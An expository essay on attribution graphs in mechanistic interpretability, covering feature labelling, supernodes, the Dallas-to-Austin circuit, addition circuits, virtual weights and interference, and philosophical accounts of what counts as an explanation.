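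Human labels can be wrong too, and addition is a rare case where we can check them. There are only 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers below 100, so one can plot which of them activate a feature. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels they had based on text passages alone. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the passages, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

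This changes the explanation. A feature for sums ending in 5 should also respond to 7 + 8, and it would hold the result of a calculation. The actual feature responds to only one combination of digits and is an intermediate step in that calculation. No such plot exists for most subjects, and Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse their labels must be for dozens of slightly different features related to refusing a request.

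### Supernodes

Even with correct labels, a graph usually has too many features that do nearly the same thing. On the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For "DAG", it only matters that the word starts with a D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues combine such nodes into a supernode, which becomes one box in the diagram.

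They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. Depending on the claim they are making, they also group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

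Which features belong together depends on the prompt. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters for the question about Dallas, so the feature belongs with the other Texas features. On a prompt about legislation, it might belong in a different group. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

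The arrows between boxes also require a calculation. Each one is a weighted average over the members t of the target group:

edge(S→T) = Σₜ x(t) · share(S→t) / Σₜ x(t)

Here share(S→t) is the share of t's input that comes from the source group S, and x(t) is the share that comes from outside t's own group. Weighting by x(t) makes a feature count for less when most of its input comes from its own group. Suppose one Texas feature gets all its input from outside the group, 80% of it from Dallas features. A second gets half its input from the first Texas feature and 30% from Dallas features. The arrow from Dallas to Texas then has a weight of (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5, or about 0.63.

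Grouping features to suit a claim can make the computation look tidier than it was. As a precaution, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results of any intervention, so they couldn't regroup features to improve those results. But they had already seen the graph, and they could still have grouped features to fit the story they expected.

The final diagram usually also leaves out some of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues omit parts that they consider necessary but boring, such as features representing that an addition prompt is a maths problem. They therefore chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the published diagrams account for. The completeness scores above apply to the pruned graphs that the diagrams come from.

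### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues ended up with a diagram of the two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate a group labelled "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which also activates "say Austin". The Texas and "say a capital" groups also raise the logit of "Austin" directly.

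The graph also contains the shortcut, as positive edges that lead from the Dallas features to "Austin" without going through Texas. We might expect such edges if the two cities often appear in the same texts, although the graph can't show how training produced them. Lindsey and colleagues mention the shortcut but focus on the two-step route. They also noticed a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely precisely when it is the probable next word. They suspect that this feature helps regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't certain.

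This account describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas group largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" stopped the model from naming a capital.

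These results are consistent with two inputs that meet at "say Austin". They don't distinguish the two-step route from the shortcut, because inhibiting the Dallas features weakens both. A further experiment distinguishes them better. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Dallas" replaced by "Oakland". It had the same structure, but with California features instead of Texas features and "say Sacramento" instead of "say Austin". When they then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

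The Dallas features were still active in this experiment, so the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin", but it wasn't strong enough to keep that answer. This is good evidence that the model's answer can depend on an intermediate representation of the state. It doesn't show how much each route contributed in the original run, since the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features. Some swaps to places other than US states needed larger activations. Such interventions show that whole groups of features can steer the output, but they are a much coarser test than checking each edge.

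### Automating the work

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one or two hours. Interventions take more time. This is fast for a research project but far too slow for analyzing thousands of prompts.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, tried to automate labelling and grouping. A language model lists the concepts in a prompt and writes a few short test sentences about them, such as "The capital city of Delaware is Dover". The program records where in each sentence a feature is most active, and fixed rules turn this record into a label. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the sentences gets that word as its label. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks mostly on words like "is" or "the" gets the label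 "say X", where X is a nearby content word. The rules classify features whose activity is spread across a sentence as representing a relationship. Features with the same type and label are grouped into a supernode.

The 2025 version covered five prompts on Gemma-2-2B. The resulting graphs had an average completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the full graphs. This score is little evidence about the quality of the labels, because it depends on which nodes the program keeps and not on how it names or groups them. The program's groups also scored higher than geometric clusters on a measure of whether their features peak on the same token (0.425 against 0.183), but the program's rules select for something very similar. Birardi acknowledged that the validation was only correlational.

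A 2026 revision, with Gonçalo Paulo as co-author, tested the labels with swaps like the one from Texas to California. For each of 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, the program suppressed features it had labelled with one state's names and amplified those for the other. The model produced the new capital for 72.8% of the pairs, counting a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked after a search over strengths. The rate was 31% with all the groups at one fixed strength. Random sets of features of the same size succeeded for 0.7% of the pairs, even with three attempts each and a search over strengths. The labels therefore contain information about what the features do, at least for states. The best rate was 41.7% on questions about the founders of companies and 18.9% on painters' first names.

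The Dallas prompt allowed a comparison with human work, because Neuronpedia has a graph for it in which people selected and labelled 22 features. The program had labelled 458. Birardi and Paulo used each set to try to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states. The human groups succeeded for 38 states and the program's groups for 40. When they shuffled the human labels among the same 22 features, the method failed for every state. Amplifying the most influential features without regard to labels worked for six states at most. The influence score used for pruning is evidently a poor guide to which features encode the answer, although this comparison is a little unfair to the score because the unlabelled features had to be amplified all at once. The human groups needed an average of 4 amplified features per attempt, compared with about 97 for the program's groups.

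Two other projects from 2026 don't use hand-written rules for the labels. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons by which words of the prompt activate them and which outputs they raise or lower. When standard clustering methods were used on questions about state capitals, the two neurons in 10% to 23% of the pairs within a group had opposing effects on every output considered, which suggests one reason why simple clustering had not been enough. The new method reduced this to 0.1% or less, though a person still had to choose the number of groups. A language model then wrote a label for each group. Arora and colleagues scored the labels by how well a model could use them to predict what activates the group and how the group affects the output. Predictions from the automatic labels were better than those from human labels for effects on the output, with an average correlation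 of 0.81 against 0.65, and about equally good for what activates the group.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a simpler method, in which a language model sorts features into groups based on short descriptions of them. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. The test used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. Another model read the description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groups of similar size. This shows that the descriptions fit the groups, but a group can be easy to describe without being a step in the computation. The method also ignores each feature's layer, position and edges. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, and the human labels also turned out to be wrong.

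### "About a quarter of the prompts"

Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, though they add that this is difficult to quantify precisely. They developed the method and judged the graphs themselves, and they do not define "satisfying" or say how many prompts they tried.

In each of their case studies, the graph pointed to a mechanism that one can describe in a few sentences, and interventions on the main groups had roughly the expected effects. This may be what they had in mind. Even for the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues say that they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure is not the share of the computation that the method explains.

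The fraction also depends on which prompts they tried, and these were not a random sample. Researchers who want to learn something from a graph will probably favour short prompts with a clear answer, which would make a quarter too high an estimate for ordinary text. They may also have tried some prompts because they expected the method to struggle, which would make the estimate too low. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, nearly every graph for the 100 questions about capitals contained the intermediate place, so someone who tried only such questions would report a far higher success rate with the same kind of tool.

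When an attribution graph fails to explain an output well, a reader can't tell from the graph why it failed. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned.

The published examples come from the successful quarter. Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". One good case is enough to establish that a mechanism occurs in the model, but selection can distort estimates of how often it occurs or how well the method would work on a new prompt. Anyone who reads enough graphs will also find a few that look convincing by chance. To guard against this, Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their validation experiments only after they had picked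 a case.

A less selective sample is possible now that software can label the graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* computed graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out those with an uninteresting next word. A language model rated the annotated graphs, and people looked at the ten highest-rated and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many of the active features related to rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so this doesn't give a success rate either.

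## Explaining one run and explaining the general rule

An attribution graph that explains one output well may be little help in explaining the next. After a house fire, an investigator might conclude that a faulty heater set the curtains alight. This is a singular explanation, which gives the causes of one event. "Faulty heaters cause fires" is a general explanation, which describes what a kind of thing does. We can know either explanation without knowing the other, since a house with a faulty heater may burn down because of a candle, and a heater may start a fire only because someone had pushed the curtains against it.

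An attribution graph explains a single run of the model. Its nodes are activations from that run, and its edges depend on the run's attention patterns. A feature's description, such as "responds to Texas", is general because researchers base it on many passages of text. A circuit of features and the virtual weights between them is also general, because those weights are the same on every prompt.

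We can describe a feature correctly and still not know what it did in a particular run. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the features for "digital" contributed only the letter D. The word "National" hardly influenced the logit of "DAG" along the routes that the graph covers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the attention heads attended. We could learn from a list of perfectly described active features that the model had represented both words, but not that only one of them had supplied a letter.

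### One sum

Addition is a good case for comparing the two kinds of explanation, because researchers can run every problem of a given size. Ameisen and colleagues computed a graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95". Early features pick out the last digit of each number, its rough size and the number itself. The computation then runs along several paths at once:

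- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate features for this combination of digits. These in turn activate features for sums ending in 5.
- On the rough-size path, features for "around 30" and "around 59" activate features for combinations of rough sizes, which activate features for sums around 92.

A third path has intermediate precision. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which help raise the logit of "95".

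Ameisen and colleagues use the name lookup table features for those that respond to a combination, such as 6 and 9. The model needs some step of this kind because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers:

input(a + b) = g(a) + h(b)

It follows that

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose that a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Both inputs on the left are then above the feature's threshold, so at least one input on the right must be above it too. The feature is therefore also active for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. No feature can get from the two numbers to "the sum is 5" in one step.

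The researchers tested the paths by inhibiting groups of features. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Inhibiting the rough-size features weakened the rough-size path and left the last-digit path alone.

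This is good evidence about how the model added 36 and 59. But the graph has no node for 7 + 8, which also gives a last digit of 5, because the features for that combination weren't active. The graph also can't show whether the 6-and-9 features would play the same role in 16 + 49.

### Ten thousand sums

The virtual weights can help with both questions. For the features of a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from a source s to a target t is

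V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d(s, ℓ)) · e(t)

with the same sum over layers as in the weight of an edge. It is the part of that weight that comes from information staying at the same token position.

Ameisen and colleagues used the same 10,000 sums as for checking their labels, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. For the 18-layer model, they published a map of the virtual weights among 2,931 such features. Most connections made sense given which sums activate the features at either end. Features for a particular number feed lookup features, which feed features for properties of the sum. For example, features for a sum ending in 5 receive input from the 6-and-9 features, the 7-and-8 features and others like them.

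Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the very last layers. The researchers therefore describe addition as a set of cooperating heuristics rather than a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead explain it through numbers arranged on a helix.

The map shows a general pattern, and the 36 + 59 graph is one case of it. The map doesn't show how much each path contributed to "95", because this depends on the activations in that run. It also doesn't show how information about 36 reached the equals sign, because attention heads carried it there and virtual weights don't include attention heads. The graph shows both, although it takes the attention patterns as given.

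The map had to be restricted to sums to be readable. Ameisen and colleagues also found readable connections into features for harmful requests, which receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But they found connections between features across all text mostly hard to understand.

### Connections that make no difference

One cause is interference. Superposition forces the directions of features to overlap, so nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight. Two features may even have a large virtual weight although no text ever activates both. Such a weight never affects what the model does, but it looks like an important connection in a list of weights.

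In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games. Many connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the top one in a million, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of those pairs may be active together in text outside the sample, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

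Attribution graphs avoid the problem for inactive features, since a source with zero activation has an edge of zero. To get a similar benefit without settling for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues weighted each connection by how the two features behave across many texts. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(i→j) = V(i→j) × E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here E is an average over the data, aᵢ is the source's activation, and aⱼ is the target's. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on moments when the target is strongly active. If the two are never active together, the fraction is zero.

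Suppose, with invented numbers, that sources A and B feed the same target. Source A has a virtual weight of 5 but is never active when the target is, so its TWERA is 0. Source B has a virtual weight of 0.5 and a weighted average activation of 4, so its TWERA is 2 and it ranks above A. For the game feature, this kind of reordering removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for the sport ultimate frisbee.

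Now suppose source C has a virtual weight of only 0.05 but a weighted average activation of 60. Its TWERA is 3, so it ranks above B. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values, so the correction does more than remove interference. Statistics about which features occur together largely determine the ranking.

TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the correction sets an important connection to zero. TWERA leaves out routes through attention as well. Unlike the virtual weight, a TWERA value depends on the texts used to compute its averages, so it describes the model on that particular data.

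### Interference in a one-layer model

None of this established that particular weights in a trained language model were interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this directly on a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP layer and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

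They measured two properties of a weight. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's logit,

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability of the token. A large weight can have a tiny effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have made very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is almost 1,800 times as much.

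The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The strongest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight is clear evidence of interference, and this evidence doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the connection runs from one token to another. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and puts "E" second, behind "T".

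A weight's size was an unreliable guide to whether it was helpful, since helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude. The strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text made sense, but a feature for the ends of French words had strong connections to Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide, because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In the middle of the range, though, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

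Raw weights can mislead even when we know what activates a feature. One feature is active at line breaks in code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancel. The input that matters comes from earlier code tokens, also through attention, but it is about as strong at other whitespace as at line breaks. The feature stays inactive at other whitespace because those whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to it. A list of the strongest positive connections would miss this explanation.

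Removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1 nats. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half helped on average, and tens of percent helped by a statistically clear margin. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, which is still about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit.

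So interference is real, but removing it didn't leave a circuit a person could read. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would help much and suspect that different units are needed. They also confirm that avoiding interference was the original reason for studying graphs of single prompts. The result comes from a very small model, and larger ones may behave differently, but the measurements take far too much computation to repeat on every weight of a large model.

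### One task and several circuits

Much research on circuits has looked for the circuit for a task, which covers more than one run but less than the whole model. A standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". Researchers usually score each connection by its average effect over many such prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. Averaging assumes that the model does the task in much the same way each time.

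Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this assumption by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, explains why attention heads attend where they do, which attribution graphs take as given. It splits a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, so that, leaving aside scaling, the attention score between positions i and j becomes

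score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

where uₖ and vₖ are the paired directions and σₖ is the strength of the pair. The output of an earlier component along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one, starting with the highest, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats this for each attention head it reaches.

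On the Dallas prompt, ACC++ traced part of Gemma-2-2B's answer to a head in layer 18 that attends from "is" to "Dallas" and moves information about "Austin" to the end of the prompt. A signal from the MLP layer before it caused the head to attend there. ACC++ doesn't explain what caused that MLP layer to produce the signal, so its circuits also have gaps.

For the main experiment, Franco and colleagues wrote 15 versions of the sentence about giving, each with the recipient named either first, as in "Mary and John … John gave", or second. They made 100 prompts for each combination of version and name order, 3,000 in total, and ran them on three models. They traced a circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. To compare two circuits, they calculated the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the edges and directions appearing in either circuit that don't appear in both. They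 then clustered the circuits by distance.

| Model | Average nodes | Average edges | How the circuits cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 | 154 | two clusters, one for each order of names |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | many small clusters, mostly by wording |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87 | 215 | no sharp division by order or wording |

None of the three models had a single circuit for the task, and only GPT-2 had two clearly distinct ones. In both of its clusters, the same attention head copies the recipient's name to the end of the prompt, but different signals guide it. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the main signal marks "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, this signal would pick the wrong person, so the head relies on broader cues about parallel structure. Describing the head as one that copies names would be correct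 for both clusters, but it wouldn't explain how the head is directed to the right name in either.

These labels are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote them, and another model judged whether each label distinguished the texts that most activate its signal from random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

The number of circuits also depends on how finely one describes them. When Franco and colleagues compared only which heads and MLP layers were present, the groups were less distinct than when they also compared edges and directions. Similarly, the multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but its circuits formed groups by language within each order of names. Circuits for related languages were more alike (the correlation with a measure of syntactic distance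 was 0.83), although four languages give only six pairs to compare. One could reasonably say that mGPT has one circuit for the task with local variations, or several circuits with shared parts.

Evidence from similar prompts can improve the explanation of a single run. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) applied a standard method for finding task circuits to single prompts about indirect objects. With 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections, the circuit for a single prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit based on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the difference to noise in the method's scores, which averaging over many prompts reduces. In one case, the method failed when applied to a prompt directly but found small, accurate circuits for that prompt when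 applied to paraphrases of it.

### From one graph to a rule

An execution trace records every step that a program takes on one input. It omits branches that the program would take only on other inputs. On one view, attribution graphs are execution traces and therefore only a step toward the real goal. Ameisen and colleagues describe that goal as a circuit whose units and connections are interpretable and valid on every input. They write that their work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

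Franco and colleagues treat the prompt-specific circuit as the proper unit of study. In an earlier version of their paper, they argue that a task has a family of mechanisms rather than one circuit, and suggest that this may partly explain why circuits for the same task can vary between analyses. Their GPT-2 results give one reason to study prompts separately. The signals that guide the name-copying head from the last position have negative cosine similarity between the two typical circuits, so they point in partly opposite directions. Averaging them would cancel some of each and could produce a circuit that describes no actual run.

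But a description of a cluster of circuits is also a general claim. For example, "When the recipient comes second, GPT-2 marks the second name in the pair" is a rule that covers half of the prompts. So I think the two positions differ mostly on how many prompts we should expect a single rule to cover.

 

A single graph is weak evidence for a general rule. If a step is missing on a fraction q of prompts, the chance of finding it in all of n randomly chosen graphs is (1 − q)ⁿ. At the 5% level, one graph that contains the step rules out only values of q above 95%, while 100 such graphs rule out values above about 3%. The prompts must also cover the rule's whole intended range. A hundred sentences with the recipient in second place would mislead us about how GPT-2 handles the other order. Some steps also occur on only some of the prompts. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhyme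 words in about half of the poems.

It can be hard to tell whether the same step recurs across graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes the word is active in only some contexts. To compare graphs, an analyst therefore has to group features by role, and if the groups are broad enough, the same step will appear in almost any graph.

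Virtual weights provide a check that doesn't depend on such groupings. If the step from one feature to another comes from a strong virtual weight, we have reason to expect the same step wherever the first feature is active, unless other inputs outweigh it. If the step depends on attention, we also need to know what makes the heads attend the same way on other prompts.

The general rule should also predict the results of interventions on prompts that weren't used to find it. For addition, inhibiting the 6-and-9 features during 16 + 49 should disturb the last digit of the answer but not its rough size, while inhibiting them during 17 + 48 should have very little effect. Even if these predictions failed, the graph for 36 + 59 could still correctly explain that one sum.

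## What philosophers and interpretability researchers ask of an explanation

Whether a graph explains a single sum depends on what we require of an explanation, and interpretability researchers haven't settled this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of explanation, each with different requirements.

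We can test an account of explanation on the complete printout of the Dallas run, this time with the model's weights and equations included. The printout is accurate and complete, but it doesn't help a reader understand the output. If it counts as a satisfactory explanation under some account, that account must be missing a requirement.

### Deriving the output from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets four conditions for an explanation. It must logically imply a description of the event, contain general laws that the derivation needs, be testable, and be true. One example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops and then rises, because the glass tube warms and expands before the mercury does. We can deduce both movements from the laws of thermal expansion and a few facts about the thermometer. We could also have predicted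 them, and Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction.

The printout passes this test because the model's equations hold for every prompt, and the logits follow from those equations and the Dallas prompt by arithmetic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call such a trace a formal proof that the model gives this output for this input. Philosophers have no generally accepted criterion for laws, as Woodward points out in the survey chapter *Explanation*, so it is hard to rule out the printout on the ground that a single model's weights are not a law of nature.

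That chapter also describes two standard counterexamples to this account. We can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, the law that men who take birth control pills don't become pregnant, together with the fact that John Jones takes them, implies that he won't become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason.

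Both problems carry over to attribution graphs, so edges that add up are not enough for a satisfactory explanation. In the toy graph above, the edges into the logit of "Austin" add up to 2.0, so we can deduce the Texas feature's edge from the total and the other edges: 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2. The deduction is valid, but the logit didn't cause the Texas feature's contribution. Many neurons in the printout are also like John Jones's pills, in that they enter into the arithmetic without affecting which token gets the highest logit.

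### What would have happened otherwise

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) requires an explanation to let us answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the formula for the electric field around a long charged wire lets us calculate how the field would change with more charge or at a greater distance, and shows that the field would be the same whether the wire was copper or iron.

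These questions are about interventions, which change one thing and affect the outcome only through that thing. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but moving the dial by hand doesn't cause one, so the barometer reading doesn't explain the storm. The relation between cause and effect must also be invariant, meaning that it holds under at least some interventions.

Hitchcock and Woodward give an example that looks very much like part of an attribution graph. The height of a plant depends on water and fertiliser:

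height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. This is no law of nature. It still explains the height if, for some changes in water and fertiliser, it correctly predicts how much the height would change. The input of a feature is a sum of the same form, with the error node in place of U.

By this standard, a graph can explain an output even if its predictions hold only for a limited range of changes. In the toy graph, halving the contribution of "Dallas" to the Texas feature lowers the logit of "Austin" by 0.48, as the edges predict. Removing the whole contribution pushes the feature below its threshold, and the edges no longer predict the change in the logit correctly.

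The values in the printout come from one run, so we can't use them alone to answer what-if questions. With the weights and equations we can answer all of them, but only by computing another run, which gives us a second printout. If we judged explanations only by how many what-if questions they let us answer, the full weights would be a better explanation than any diagram of Texas features, which points to a weakness in Woodward's account. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that early versions of the account can justify high-level explanations but apparently can't show that they are ever better than fine-grained ones.

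Woodward's 1997 paper also covers only regularities and averages. It leaves out single events because of cases such as those with a backup cause, which would have produced the same outcome if the actual cause had been absent. An attribution graph explains a single event, so it can't avoid such cases.

### Parts that work together and parts that matter

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), the field is looking for mechanisms in the sense used by Carl Craver and other philosophers: sets of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. For an attribution graph, this means the nodes should represent working parts of the model, the edges should represent what these parts do to each other, and we should be able to see how they fit together. To explain the Dallas run, we would need to know not only which features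 were active but also that the Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed into "say Austin".

The printout describes parts, activities and organisation, but only at the level of arithmetic. A reader couldn't tell which of the many multiplications together move information about Texas from one position to another. The printout is no less mechanistic for this, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms, as Williams and colleagues stress. For example, a neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity or explain it through ion channels. Which level matters most depends largely on what researchers want to do, and the printout is at the wrong level for finding out whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

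In the 2008 book *Depth*, the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a procedure for deciding what an explanation can leave out. We start with a causal account detailed enough to entail the event. We then remove every detail we can without losing the entailment, and replace exact values with vaguer ones where these suffice. Whatever remains made a difference to the event. The printout fails this test because it includes everything. We would even replace the exact logit of "Austin" with a range, because any sufficiently high value gives the same answer.

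Woodward's survey describes an objection by Christopher Hitchcock that shows why tracing a causal process isn't enough to explain an outcome. A cue stick leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, which passes some of it to the eight ball. A complete trace of the collision would include the chalk as well as the momentum, but the chalk is irrelevant to where the eight ball goes. Similarly, an attention head might copy two facts about "Dallas" to the position of "is", that the city is in Texas and that the word has a capital letter, even if only the state affects the answer.

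Pruning an attribution graph roughly follows Strevens's procedure, but it keeps the nodes with most of the influence. It doesn't check whether "Austin" would still be the model's top output without the nodes it removes.

### Why Austin and not Sacramento?

"Why did the model answer 'Austin'?" can be more than one question, depending on which alternative to "Austin" we have in mind. For van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. These questions usually contrast what happened with something that didn't, which philosophers call the foil. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses a famine in India to show that the cause we need to cite depends on the foil. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the failure to build up food reserves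 may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

The printout doesn't answer either kind of question, because it doesn't compare "Austin" with anything in particular. For an attribution graph, we can make the comparison exact. The denominators of the softmax cancel when we divide one probability by another:

log (p("Austin") / p("Sacramento")) = logit of "Austin" − logit of "Sacramento"

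Each logit is a sum of edges, so their difference is too:

difference = Σ_s [A(s→"Austin") − A(s→"Sacramento")]

A source that raises both logits equally contributes nothing to the difference between them. The table below adds two more logits to the toy graph, again with invented numbers. It includes "located" because the sentence could also have continued with "is located in".

| Source | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "located" | "Austin" minus "Sacramento" | Average of both cities minus "located" |
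|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0 |
| capital feature | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| error node | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| token "state" | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The answer to "Why Austin and not Sacramento?" is the Texas feature, which traces back to the token "Dallas". The capital feature is not part of this answer, although it contributed 0.6 to the logit of "Austin". If we ask "Why a city and not a verb?" instead, the answer is the capital feature, which traces back to the token "capital", and the Texas feature is not included. A graph of the logit of "Austin" alone doesn't separate the two answers.

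The unexplained share of the answer also depends on the question, so a graph can be nearly complete for one question about an output but not for another. Error nodes account for 32% of the logit of "Austin", including their effect through the Texas feature. They account for about 24% of its lead over "Sacramento" and only 6% of the cities' lead over "located".

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that the two questions also have different answers in a real model. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states, but it no longer named a capital when they inhibited the "say a capital" group.

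Even a graph of one logit may contain an implicit foil. Hanna and Ameisen subtract the average scoring vector over the vocabulary, so their graphs in effect explain why the model preferred a token to the average token. That comparison is a reasonable default, but few people would ask for it when studying the Dallas prompt.

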